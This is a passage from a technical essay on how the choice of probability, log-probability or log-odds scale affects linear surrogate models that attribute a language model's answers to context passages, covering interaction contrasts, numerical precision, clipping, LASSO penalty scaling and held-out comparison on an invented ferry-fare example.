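Suppose the background chance of the answer is 0.05, and each passage independently produces the answer with probability 0.7. The chance of failure is 0.95 with neither passage, 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 with one, and 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 with both.

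| | Neither | One | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.715 | 0.9145 | −0.47 |
| log(1−p) | −0.05 | −1.26 | −2.46 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −2.94 | 0.92 | 2.37 | −2.41 |

Neither passage changes the other's chance of producing the answer, yet the contrast of −2.41 in log-odds looks like strong redundancy. If the passages' effects had added in log-odds, the probability of the answer with both present would have been 0.992.

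Under the noisy-OR, a passage's effect in log-odds also depends heavily on the background probability. A passage with a 0.7 chance of producing the answer adds 3.9 to the log-odds when the background probability is 0.05, and 14.7 when it is one in a million. The passage brings the probability to about 0.7 in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the starting log-odds.

Henrion used the noisy-OR in a system for diagnosing diseased apple trees. An expert put the chance of late-season growth at 0.1 with no known cause, 0.6 with one cause, 0.8 with another, and 0.9 with both. From the first three numbers, the noisy-OR predicts 0.91 for the chance with both causes, and additive log-odds predict 0.98.

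Epidemiologists have argued about the same choice since at least 1958, when the biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked whether to count the living or the dead. Colnet and colleagues illustrate the choice with Russian roulette. One pull of the trigger with one bullet in six chambers leaves a person with 5/6 of their previous chance of survival, whatever that chance was. It raises the risk of death by 17 percentage points for somebody otherwise safe, but by only 7 points for somebody who already had a 60% risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues apply this reasoning to allergic reactions to penicillin. If the conditions that make penicillin sufficient for a reaction are equally common in two groups and independent of the other causes, the survival ratio is the same in both groups even when their baseline risks differ.

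Following Sheps, they recommend comparing survivors when a treatment raises the risk and deaths when it lowers it. In a context with both supporting and opposing passages, this would mean using log(1−p) for some passages and log p for others. A linear surrogate has only one output scale, so it cannot switch between them.

Effects add in probability when the passages lead to the answer in ways that cannot both occur. Suppose a question asks for the Sunday fare on "the island ferry", which could mean either of two routes, and a Sunday crossing costs £12 on both. One passage gives the fares for the northern route and the other for the southern. If the model's probability is split between the two readings, each passage raises the probability of "£12" only under the reading it covers. The probability might be 0.05 with neither passage, 0.50 with the northern fares, 0.40 with the southern fares,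 and 0.85 with both. The contrast is zero in probability and −0.80 in log-odds.

Using the log-odds scale therefore assumes that effects add on that scale, and the lack of upper and lower limits on log-odds does not make this assumption true. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) notes that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep the odds ratio, the risk ratio or the risk difference constant between populations. Bayes' rule supplies such a mechanism for passages, but only if the reader follows the rule and the passages meet its conditions. Colnet and colleagues prove that every effect measure suits some process.

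### Why at most one of these scales usually fits

Log-odds equal log p minus log(1−p), so the contrast in log-odds equals the contrast in log p minus the contrast in log(1−p). In the noisy-OR example, the contrast in log(1−p) is zero, so the contrast in log p is −2.41, the same as in log-odds.

If two of these three contrasts are zero, so is the third. A zero contrast in log p means that f11 × f00 = f10 × f01, and if the contrast in log(1−p) is also zero, then f11 + f00 = f10 + f01. Two pairs of numbers with the same product and the same sum are the same pair, so one of the passages has no effect. A similar argument covers the probability scale, except that probability and log-odds can both be additive when f11 + f00 = 1. Apart from that case, the effects of two passages that both matter can add on at most one of the four scales.

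Changing the scale is less likely to reverse the direction of an interaction than to introduce an interaction where there was none. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) shows that, in a study of COVID-19 patients, the direction of an interaction measured by relative risk can depend on whether one counts recoveries or deaths. The direction measured by the risk difference or the odds ratio does not depend on that choice. If the relative risks of recovery and death both give the same direction, so do the risk difference and the odds ratio.

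For passages, this means comparing the contrast in log p with the contrast in −log(1−p). If both are positive, the contrasts in probability and log-odds are positive too. For Fares and Calendar with Review absent, the contrasts in log p and −log(1−p) are 0.29 and 1.24, so those passages reinforce each other on all four scales. For Fares and Review with Calendar absent, they are −1.61 and +0.46, and because the signs differ, that pair's interaction could change sign between scales.

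The ferry passages therefore combine in more than one way within a single context. Fares and Calendar behave like successive steps, but Fares and Review do not.

### More than one rival answer

Additive log-odds might seem more plausible if the model computes a score for each possible answer and each passage adds a fixed amount to those scores. For a one-token answer, the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* derives the resulting log-odds. If z is the answer's score and z₁, z₂, … are its rivals' scores,

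log-odds of the answer = z − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

If a passage adds t to the answer's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, the log-odds change by exactly t, whatever the other scores are. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) uses the same algebra to argue for log-odds over log-probability, which barely changes once the answer is nearly certain, even when the scores change a lot.

But passages can also change the rivals' scores, and the logarithm of a sum is not additive. Suppose the answer scores 0 and each of two rivals scores 3. Passage one lowers the first rival's score by 5, and passage two lowers the second rival's by 5.

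| Passages kept | Answer | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Log-odds of answer | Probability of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3.69 | 0.02 |
| Passage one | 0 | −2 | 3 | −3.01 | 0.05 |
| Passage two | 0 | 3 | −2 | −3.01 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1.31 | 0.79 |

The contrast in log-odds is +3.63, even though every score in the table is additive, because removing one rival raises the log-odds little while the other remains. If both passages lowered rival 1 instead, the contrast would be −0.68, because the second passage would be lowering a rival that the first had already eliminated.

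When effects are small and the answer's own score is additive, the contrast in log-odds is approximately minus the covariance between the two passages' effects on the rivals, weighted by the rivals' current probabilities. Passages therefore tend to look jointly necessary if they weaken different rivals, and redundant if they weaken the same ones. The contrast disappears if each passage shifts all the rivals equally, or if there is only one rival.

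The problem also affects a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, imagine three equally likely urns: one with equal numbers of black and white balls, one with only white, and one with only black. Balls are drawn with replacement from an unknown urn. Drawing a single ball of either color leaves the probability of the mixed urn at one third, but drawing one of each makes it certain that the urn is the mixed one. The draws are independent given any particular urn, but not given only that the urn isn't the mixed one, because it could then be either all white or all black.

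With three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses that cover all the possibilities, the independence condition is restrictive. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proves that if the items of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given its negation, at most one item can change the probability of any one hypothesis. Johnson thinks independence given a hypothesis is often a reasonable assumption, at least approximately, but independence given its negation is much less plausible. For example, two instruments with separate errors give independent readings once the true value is fixed. If one knows only that a certain value is wrong, the readings are still correlated, because both stay close to the true value.

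A language model spreads probability over a whole vocabulary of possible next tokens, so effects cannot normally be exactly additive in log-odds for every possible answer. Additivity may still be a good approximation for a particular answer if the same alternative dominates the others under every mask.

Jaynes gives a way around the problem in *Probability Theory*, under the heading *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*. One can always compare just two hypotheses with each other, and independent evidence then adds again. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the answer's score minus the score of one chosen rival answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this difference equals the log-odds between the two. For answers of several tokens, the analyst can use the difference between the log-probabilities of the two complete answers.

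In the example, passage one adds 5 to the answer's log-odds against rival 1 and passage two adds nothing, whether or not the other passage is present, so the effects add exactly. But passage two now gets a weight of zero, even though removing it would lower the answer's probability from 0.79 to 0.05. The comparison explains why the model preferred the answer to rival 1, but not why it gave the answer at all. Somebody may only want to know why the model answered £12 and not £7 for the ferry, in which case the narrower scale is the better choice.

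Activation patching means replacing some of a model's internal activations with those from another prompt to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cautions that the difference between two scores can rise because the correct answer gained or because the incorrect one lost, so an analyst should look at both. According to the guide, one advantage of the difference is that it doesn't change when both scores rise or fall equally.

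Log-odds against all rivals at once can still be convenient for other reasons. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) attributes a classifier's predictions to its training examples. With 1,000 classes, comparing every pair would take about a million problems. *TRAK* instead uses the log-odds of the correct class, because the training loss then has the form of a single logistic regression. This makes the method practical, but it is not evidence that the effects of deleted passages add.

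### Which scale to show the reader

A scale that makes effects add may still be a poor one for reporting them. *Rethinking Log Odds* (Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) argues this for credit scoring. Two customers have predicted default risks of 0.10 and 0.25, and a lender calls anyone at 0.5 or above high-risk. Both want to know the effect of a one-unit increase in a feature whose coefficient is 1.61 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by five. The first customer's risk would rise to 0.36 and the second's to 0.625, so only the second would become high-risk. Neither could easily see that from the coefficient.

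Their remedy is to replace the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Away from those limits, the coefficient of 1.61 becomes a 0.31 increase in probability for every customer. They report no large loss of accuracy or calibration on credit data. For passages, however, the straight line brings back a hard ceiling, so a supporting passage added once the predicted probability has reached 1 gets no credit.

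Another reason to prefer probability is that decisions depend on it. Whether a user sees the answer "£12" depends on its probability, and so does the expected harm from a wrong answer. The scale also affects people's judgement. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which the choice of scale changed how likely physicians were to prescribe a treatment, even though its effect was the same.

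Probability also makes it easier to average effects over many questions. Suppose a kind of passage raises the answer probability from 0.20 to 0.40 on one question and from 0.90 to 0.95 on another. The average rise, 0.125, equals the rise in the average probability. In log-odds, the two effects are 0.98 and 0.75, but the rise in the average probability from 0.55 to 0.675 is only 0.53, which is smaller than either effect. Statisticians call this property the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio.

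*How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that using only probability gives too much credit to whichever component pushes the model over a threshold, so one contributor among many can look like the only one that matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that when the language model GPT-2 XL recalled a fact about a subject, effects measured in probability were more concentrated on the last token of the subject's name than effects measured as differences between scores.

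*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends looking at both raw scores and probabilities. Raw scores reveal components that push an answer down, an effect that may not show in the answer's probability if that was already near zero. Probabilities allow comparisons between models whose raw scores have different ranges, and they distinguish a change in one token's score from a change in every token's score.

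An analyst can get much of the benefit of both by fitting the surrogate on a scale where effects roughly add and reporting changes in probability at stated backgrounds. Calendar has a weight of 1.48 in the ferry example's log-odds surrogate. The table converts this weight into changes in probability and compares them with the actual changes.

| Other passages present | Predicted change from adding Calendar | Actual change |
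|---|---|---|
| None | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Review | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| Fares | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Fares and Review | +0.17 | +0.35 |

A reader can understand these numbers without knowing what log-odds are. But the predictions are too high without Fares and too low with it, because Calendar and Fares do not add in log-odds, and converting the weight to probability does not fix that. Unlike someone running a clinical trial, an analyst can run the model with and without Calendar at any background worth reporting, and print the measured change next to the predicted one.

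## Computing the target and fitting the surrogate

An analyst who runs the model once per mask and stores the answer's log-probability each time can later compute the probability and log-odds without running the model again.

### From token probabilities to the three targets

For each mask, the run gives a probability for every token of the original answer. The sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, s, is the answer's log-probability. The three targets are then:

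- probability: exp(s)
- log-probability: s
- log-odds: s − log(1 − exp(s))

The last formula is log(p/(1−p)) with p = exp(s). Adding logarithms is also safer than multiplying probabilities. Five hundred tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, but their log-probability is about −112, which it can represent without trouble.

Here are the targets for an answer of 20 tokens that all have the same probability:

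| Probability of each token | Probability of the answer | Log-probability, s | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 3.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | −1.03 | −0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | −2.11 | −1.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | −10.22 | −10.22 |

Log-odds exceed log-probability by −log(1−p), which is roughly p when p is small. For a 20-token answer with a probability of 0.6 per token, the gap is about 0.00004. Many long answers are this improbable even with the full context, because the model could have worded them differently, and for those answers the two targets give nearly the same surrogate. The choice matters mainly for short answers and for long ones that are nearly certain, such as a sentence the model copies from a passage.

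When a model is uncertain about wording, the score of a whole sentence can also hide how certain the model is about the content. Suppose the price in the ferry answer is a single token, and a passage raises its probability from 0.9 to 0.99. If the answer is only the price, its log-odds rise by 2.40. If the price is in a sentence with 19 other tokens at 0.9 each, the sentence's log-odds rise by only 0.11, because the sentence as a whole stays improbable. To explain why the model gave that price, an analyst should score only the price token, given the words before it.

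### Dividing by the answer's length

Some analysts divide s by the number of tokens, T, as Kang and colleagues do for generated text. This choice is separate from the output scale. For one fixed answer, it only rescales the log-probability, so the ranking of the passages, the signs of the contrasts and R² stay the same.

Averaging over tokens does change comparisons between answers. Suppose a passage affects only the price token and adds 3 to its log-probability. The effect on s is 3 whether the answer has 2 tokens or 20, but the average effect per token is 1.5 in the short answer and 0.15 in the long one. Averaging therefore makes a passage look weaker when the answer is long. Without averaging, a passage that slightly raises the log-probability of every token in a long answer can outscore one that determines the only token of interest.

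Averaging does more damage when it comes before another transform. The quantity exp(s/T) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its log-odds are not a rescaled version of the answer's log-odds. Take a 20-token answer and two passages whose effects add exactly in log-probability:

| | Neither | One | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | −20 | −11 | −2 | 0 |
| Log-odds of the answer | −20.00 | −11.00 | −1.85 | +0.15 |
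| Log-odds of exp(s/T) | −0.54 | 0.31 | 2.25 | +1.09 |

On the bottom row, the first passage adds 0.85 and the second adds 1.94, so the passages appear to reinforce each other strongly. Averaging moved the numbers from a region where log-odds and log-probability coincide to one where they differ greatly.

One can also average the log-odds of the individual tokens. SHEN1017, in *Citelab*, hosts a copy of ContextCite's code (edited since its upload, so it may differ from the official version) that includes this as an option, though it is named as a total and the function computes a mean. The log-odds option in the same function uses the formula for the whole answer and does not divide by length. The two values can differ greatly. With 20 tokens at probability 0.95, the average token has log-odds of 2.94 and the whole answer has log-odds of −0.58. The token average can also rise a lot when the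 answer's probability hardly changes. A token that goes from 0.9999 to 0.99999 raises the average as much as one that goes from 0.1 to 0.53, though only the second change makes the answer about five times as probable.

### Precision and clipping near certainty

Raising a probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Least squares on log-odds treats the two changes as equally important, so small numerical errors near 1 can change the surrogate's weights.

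Computers store a limited number of digits for each number, and language models often run in 16-bit formats. The table gives the largest probability below 1 that each common format can hold.

| Format | Largest value below 1 | Its log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.996 | 5.5 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 0.9995 | 7.6 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.99999994 | 16.6 |
| float64 (64 bits) | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

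In both 16-bit formats, 0.9999 and 0.99999 round to exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds. The representable values just below 1 are also widely spaced. In bfloat16, the largest value below 1 is 0.992, which has log-odds of 4.8.

Most of this trouble disappears if the analyst converts the model's raw token scores to 32 or 64 bits before the softmax and avoids computing 1 − p by subtraction. The earlier softmax formula, z − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …), gives a token's log-odds from its raw score z and the other tokens' raw scores z₁, z₂, and so on. It is accurate when the token is nearly certain because it subtracts a small number from a large one. The token's log-probability is then −log(1 + exp(−x)), where x is its log-odds, and adding these log-probabilities over tokens gives s.

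The best formula for computing the remaining term, log(1 − exp(s)), depends on s. When s is above about −0.7, log(−expm1(s)) is better, because the library function expm1 computes exp(s) − 1 without first rounding exp(s). Below that, log1p(−exp(s)) is better, because log1p(x) computes log(1 + x) accurately for small x.

SHEN1017's copy of the code computes token log-odds accurately, but then applies log1p(−exp(s)) in 32-bit precision for every value of s, the answer's log-probability. Once the answer's log-odds exceed about 17, exp(s) rounds to 1 and the target becomes infinite. For a one-token answer, the token's log-odds are already the target, so the later steps can only lose precision.

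The code also runs the model in mixed precision, so much of the arithmetic is 16-bit. No later formula can restore digits that the model has rounded off. If the model outputs raw scores in bfloat16, scores between 16 and 32 are rounded to multiples of 0.125, so a difference of 0.05 in log-odds between two masks may be entirely due to rounding.

Analysts usually prevent infinite targets by clipping the probabilities. They choose a small number ε, then raise any probability below ε to ε and lower any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The code copy does no clipping, so it can produce infinite values. However, clipping limits the range of a scale that analysts often choose because it is unbounded.

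Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −2 with neither of two passages, 3 with either one and 8 with both, so that each passage adds 5. Clipping with ε = 0.001 caps the target at 6.91. This changes the contrast from 0 to −1.09, which makes the passages look redundant when they are not, and lowers the least-squares weight of each passage from 5 to 4.45. With ε = 0.01, the cap is 4.60 and the contrast is −3.40.

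Clipping at the lower bound is a bigger problem for long answers. With ε = 10⁻⁶, all targets lie between −13.8 and 13.8, so no deletion can change a target by more than 27.6. By comparison, one sentence in ContextCite's Antarctica example has a weight of 58.1. If an answer's probability stayed below one in a million under every mask, its target would always be the same and every passage would score zero.

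With stable formulas, clipping is rarely necessary. An analyst who clips should count the masks that reach the limit, then repeat the fit with a smaller ε. If the weights change, they depend partly on ε.

### How much the LASSO penalty removes

The penalty also interacts with the output scale, because LASSO subtracts a fixed amount from each weight and the weights have different units on different scales. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear model.Lasso*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, the fit minimises

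(1/2n) × (sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of absolute weights)

where n is the number of masks. With independent coin-toss masks and large n, the columns of zeros and ones are uncorrelated and each has a variance of ¼. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each passage. If w* is the passage's ordinary least-squares weight, its part of the objective is, up to a constant,

⅛(w − w*)² + α|w|

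For positive w, the derivative is (w − w*)/4 + α, which is zero at w = w* − 4α. Negative weights move up by the same amount, and any weight between −4α and 4α becomes exactly zero.

Standardising means subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, here ½. The coefficient on the standardised column is w/2, and the penalty shrinks that coefficient by α, so w shrinks by 2α. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give a general solution for uncorrelated columns of zeros and ones. In scikit-learn's units, each weight shrinks by αs/(q(1−q)), where q is the share of ones in the column and s is now the number the analyst divides the column by. With q = ½, this is 4α for s = 1 and 2α for s = ½.

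Cohen-Wang and colleagues always use α = 0.01 for ContextCite. On raw 0/1 masks, this takes 0.04 off each weight. An effect of 4 in log-odds becomes 3.96, which nobody would notice. On the probability scale the same penalty is severe:

| | Probability: least squares | Probability: LASSO | Log-odds: least squares | Log-odds: LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 0.59 | 0.55 | 4.08 | 4.04 |
| Calendar | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
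| Review | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The LASSO penalty removes about a quarter of Review's weight on the probability scale and 2% on the log-odds scale. A passage that raises the answer's probability by an average of 3 percentage points would get zero weight in the probability surrogate. If the answer's probability never exceeds 0.04 under any mask, as is normal for a long answer, no passage can have a least-squares weight above 0.04, so the LASSO returns zero for all of them. Someone who ran ContextCite on probabilities instead of log-odds and kept α at 0.01 could easily mistake the penalty's effect for an effect of the scale.

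To compare scales fairly, the analyst needs a different α for each. One way is to set α to a fraction of the smallest value that makes every weight zero. For coin-toss masks, that value is a quarter of the largest least-squares weight. In the ferry example, it is 0.15 in probability and 1.02 in log-odds. On either scale, setting α to a tenth of this value shrinks each weight by a tenth of the largest weight.

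Dividing the target by the answer's length also matters here, although it is harmless in ordinary least squares. If a program divides the log-odds by T, fits the LASSO and then multiplies the weights by T, the amount the LASSO subtracts grows by a factor of T. The table shows the effect of this and other ways of preparing the data, with 32 coin-toss masks and α = 0.01.

| Preparation | Amount subtracted | Value |
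|---|---|---|
| 0/1 masks | 4α | 0.04 |
| Standardised masks | 2α | 0.02 |
| Centred masks scaled to length 1 | 2α√n | 0.11 |
| Standardised masks, target divided by 20 tokens | 40α | 0.40 |

Older versions of scikit-learn scaled features to length 1 when a user turned on the built-in normalising option. The developers deprecated that option in version 1.0 and told users to standardise in a separate step beforehand. If someone updates their code this way without adjusting α, the penalty becomes much weaker.

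ContextCite's published algorithm passes the masks and log-odds straight to the LASSO, and the paper's appendix gives α without mentioning standardisation or division by length. A program may still do either before it calls the LASSO, and a small test can show whether a given version does. The analyst gives the fitting routine all eight masks of three passages, made-up log-odds that are exactly 4 higher when the first passage is present, and an answer length of 20. With α = 0.01, the returned weight for the first passage is 3.96 if the routine uses raw masks and 3.98 if it standardises them. If the routine also divides by length, the weights are 3.20 and 3.60 respectively.

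The penalty's effect also depends on the share of masks that keep a passage. If an analyst keeps each passage with probability 0.9, to stay closer to the full prompt, the subtraction is about 11α for raw masks and 3.3α for standardised ones. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing each column by its variance removes this dependence for the LASSO, but makes the estimated weights more variable. They also point out that real columns are almost never uncorrelated. With 32 masks and 98 sentences, the columns cannot all be uncorrelated, so 4α is only an approximate guide to the size of the penalty.

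### Transforming the output or fitting a link function

So far the surrogate has been a straight-line fit to transformed probabilities. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the general recipe with the loss left open, and squared error as one example. An analyst can instead leave the probabilities alone and put the transform inside the model:

predicted probability = σ(b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d)

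The log-odds is then a link function, meaning a function that relates the expected output to a sum of effects, as in logistic regression. The weights are still in log-odds. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one mask is

−f log p̂ − (1−f) log(1−p̂)

where f is the measured probability and p̂ the predicted one. A logistic-regression program that accepts only yes-or-no outcomes can do this if the analyst enters each mask twice, as a "yes" with weight f and as a "no" with weight 1−f.

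If the passages' effects add exactly in log-odds, least squares on log-odds and cross-entropy find the same weights. Otherwise the weights can differ, because the two methods weight errors differently. Least squares penalizes an error of a given size in log-odds equally at every mask. Under cross-entropy, a small error δ in log-odds raises the loss by about ½p(1−p)δ² above its minimum. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so the same error counts about 2,500 times less at the second mask. Rounding errors in p near 1 therefore do little harm to the cross-entropy fit.

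The two methods rank the ferry passages differently, although both report log-odds:

| | Least squares on log-odds | Sigmoid link with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 4.08 | 4.01 |
| Calendar | 1.48 | 1.90 |
| Review | 1.84 | 1.42 |

Review has its largest effects in log-odds when Fares is absent and "£12" is very unlikely, and cross-entropy gives those masks little weight. Calendar has its largest effects when Fares is present and the probability is in the middle of its range. The predictions show the same trade-off.

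| Passages kept | Actual probability | Least squares on log-odds | Sigmoid link with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Review | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fares and Calendar | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Fares and Review | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Without a penalty, the cross-entropy fit also reproduces each passage's average effect on probability, while keeping its predictions between 0 and 1. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero, so the errors p̂ − f sum to zero over the masks that keep that passage. The intercept makes them sum to zero over all masks, so they also sum to zero over the masks that delete the passage. The average predicted probability therefore equals the actual average both with Calendar kept (0.48) and with Calendar deleted (0.25). The difference, 0.23, is Calendar's Banzhaf value on the probability scale.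 Matching these average effects may explain why the fit's ranking of Calendar and Review agrees with the probability surrogate's.

Cross-entropy gives little weight to improbable masks, which is a weakness for long answers. In the Antarctica example, deleting either main sentence multiplies the odds by a factor far below one in a billion. Once the predicted and actual probabilities are both practically zero, a surrogate weight of 30 gives about the same cross-entropy as one of 58. Least squares on the log-odds separates the two weights because an error counts equally whether the target is −60 or −2. Least squares on log-odds or log-probability is therefore better suited to long answers, while cross-entropy suits short answers whose probability varies through the middle of the range.

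The penalty needs another adjustment if the analyst changes the loss. For example, *Logistic Regression with l1 Regularization*, a tutorial for the optimisation package CVXR, maximises the average log-likelihood minus λ times the sum of absolute weights. Cross-entropy is flatter than squared error by the factor p(1−p), so when effects are small and each passage is kept with probability 1/2, the penalty subtracts about 4λ/(p(1−p)) from each weight. At λ = 0.01 this is 0.16 if the answer's probability stays around 0.5, and about 4 if it stays around 0.99. A penalty that would barely change the weights in ContextCite's log-odds surrogate could therefore set every weight to zero in a logistic one.

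### When only sampled answers are available

Some language model providers return text without token probabilities, so the analyst has to run the model several times on each shortened prompt and count how often it gives the original answer.

Suppose all 10 runs succeed. The estimated probability is then 1 and the estimated log-odds are infinite, but the data are consistent with a wide range of lower values. A true probability of 0.74 (log-odds 1.0) would still produce ten successes about 5% of the time, and 0.93 (log-odds 2.6) would do so about half the time. True log-odds of 9 or 20 would also fit the data.

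With 10 successes in 10 runs, adding half a success and half a failure gives finite log-odds of log(10.5/0.5) = 3.04. The same correction gives 5.30 for 100 successes in 100 runs. When an answer is practically certain, the target therefore depends on the number of samples, and the correction caps it as clipping does.

A sigmoid link makes the correction unnecessary. With k successes in n runs, the mask adds k log p̂ + (n−k) log(1−p̂) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, where p̂ is the predicted probability. For 10 successes in 10 runs this is 10 log p̂, which is −6.9 at predicted log-odds of 0, −0.49 at 3 and −0.02 at 6. The mask therefore counts strongly against low predictions but hardly distinguishes between high ones, because ten runs are too few to tell them apart. The other masks, where the model gives a mixture of answers, then determine how large the weights are.

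This does not work if the answer always appears when one passage is present and never when it is absent. Raising that passage's weight then always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a penalty to get a finite weight. The size of that weight depends on the penalty, and the data show only that the effect is large.

Least squares on the probability scale also works with counts, because the observed share of successes equals the true probability on average, even for a single run. A single run has no usable log-odds, because its observed share is either 0 or 1. To estimate average effects, it is better to spread a fixed number of runs over many masks than to repeat a few masks. Repeating a mask reduces only its sampling noise, while new masks also average out the part of f that the linear surrogate misses.

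Interactions are harder to measure this way. With ten runs for each of the four masks, the interaction contrast between Fares and Review in probability has a standard error of 0.23, larger than the contrast itself (0.21). Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 220 runs per mask.

Sampling also requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. Exact matching fails for long answers, because a sentence with a probability of 0.00004 will almost never come up again in ten runs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) instead compares each sampled output with the output for the full prompt, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. It then computes Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over contexts of every size and should add up to the difference in score between the full prompt and the empty one. They may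 not add up if the program draws a new output each time it needs the same subset of passages. Storing and reusing one result per subset makes the values add up, but the stored result is still a random draw, and any error in it affects every comparison that uses that subset.

Similarity also has an upper limit, so it can saturate as probability does. For the ferry question, the analyst could count any response that gives the fare as £12, however it is worded. This measures the probability that the model gives this price, which may be close to 1 even when the probability of the full sentence is 0.12. The choice between log-probability and log-odds then matters, although it hardly mattered for the full sentence.

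## Comparing scales on held-out ablations

Once an analyst has stored the answer's log-probability for every mask, fitting surrogates on all three scales takes only two more regressions than fitting one. Comparing the surrogates is harder because each predicts a different quantity in different units, and some common measures of fit favour one scale for reasons that have little to do with how the passages combine.

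### A fair protocol

1. Draw one set of masks, run the model once on each, and set aside about a fifth of them as test masks. Every surrogate gets the same training masks and the same test masks.
2. Compute the probability, log-probability and log-odds for each mask.
3. Choose the LASSO penalty separately for each scale by cross-validation. Divide the training masks into five parts, fit to four of them, measure the squared error on the fifth, and rotate. Keep the penalty with the lowest average error.
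4. Refit each surrogate to all the training masks with its own penalty, and predict the test masks.
5. Convert every prediction to all three scales and score it on each.

The result is a three-by-three table, with a row for each scale used in fitting and a column for each scale used in scoring.

A context with five passages has only 32 masks, so random draws will repeat some of them. The analyst should split the distinct masks into training and test sets so that no mask appears in both. The test masks should also resemble the prompts that the report will describe. Masks drawn by coin toss remove about half the passages on average, so if the report is about deleting one or two passages from the full prompt, some test masks should delete only one or two.

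A shared penalty would be unfair, because it shrinks weights on the probability scale far more than those on the log-odds scale. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) predicted an image classifier's output from the set of images in its training data. For each test image, they tried 100 penalties and kept the one that worked best on 50,000 held-out models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used one fixed penalty for ContextCite, which matters little when weights are large. But in one of their examples, where Llama-3-8B names the party of an Australian politician, the largest weight is only 0.0391. If the program used raw masks of zeros and ones, the penalty had cut that weight by about half.

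### The protocol on the ferry example

With only eight masks, one can hold out each mask in turn and fit the surrogate to the other seven. The table gives the root mean squared error of the eight held-out predictions from fits without a LASSO penalty.

| Surrogate fitted to | Error in probability | Error in log-probability | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.19 | 2.03 | 2.26 |
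| Log-probability | 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Log-odds | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.01 |

Errors can be compared only within a column, because the columns use different units. In these invented numbers, the log-odds surrogate has the smallest error in every column, including the two where another surrogate was fitted to the quantity being scored.

That is a stronger result than doing best in log-odds alone, because a surrogate usually has an advantage on the scale used to fit it. Suppose a surrogate cannot distinguish two masks whose actual probabilities are 0.01 and 0.25. Least squares on probability predicts their mean, 0.13, for both masks, while least squares on log-probability predicts the mean logarithm, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05. Each prediction has the smaller squared error on its own scale, although both surrogates have the same information. If every surrogate does best on its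 own scale, the table gives no reason to prefer one, and the choice should depend on which errors matter to the reader.

Some predictions can't be converted to another scale. With no passages, the probability surrogate predicts −0.27, which has no logarithm. With all three passages, the log-probability surrogate predicts a probability of 2.68, which has no log-odds. All predictions in the table are clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, which affects two of the eight predictions for each of these surrogates and none for the log-odds surrogate.

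The limit has a large effect on the scores. With a lower limit of one in a million, the probability surrogate's error in log-probability rises from 2.03 to 5.29. An analyst should report how many predictions needed clipping and add a measure that a few extreme errors cannot dominate, such as the median absolute error. By median absolute error, the log-odds surrogate still has the smallest error in log-probability and log-odds, but the log-probability surrogate is slightly better in probability (0.068 against 0.072).

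### Why R² values from different scales are not comparable

Without the conversion, the R² values of the regressions are not comparable, because a change of scale alters both the squared error and the total variation of the outcome. R² is one minus the ratio of the two.

Suppose the answer is practically impossible without passage A, with log-odds of −20 whether or not passage B is present. Its probability is 0.5 with A alone and 0.9 with both passages. The table shows the predictions of two additive surrogates fitted to all four masks.

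| Passages kept | Actual probability | Probability surrogate | Log-odds surrogate, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

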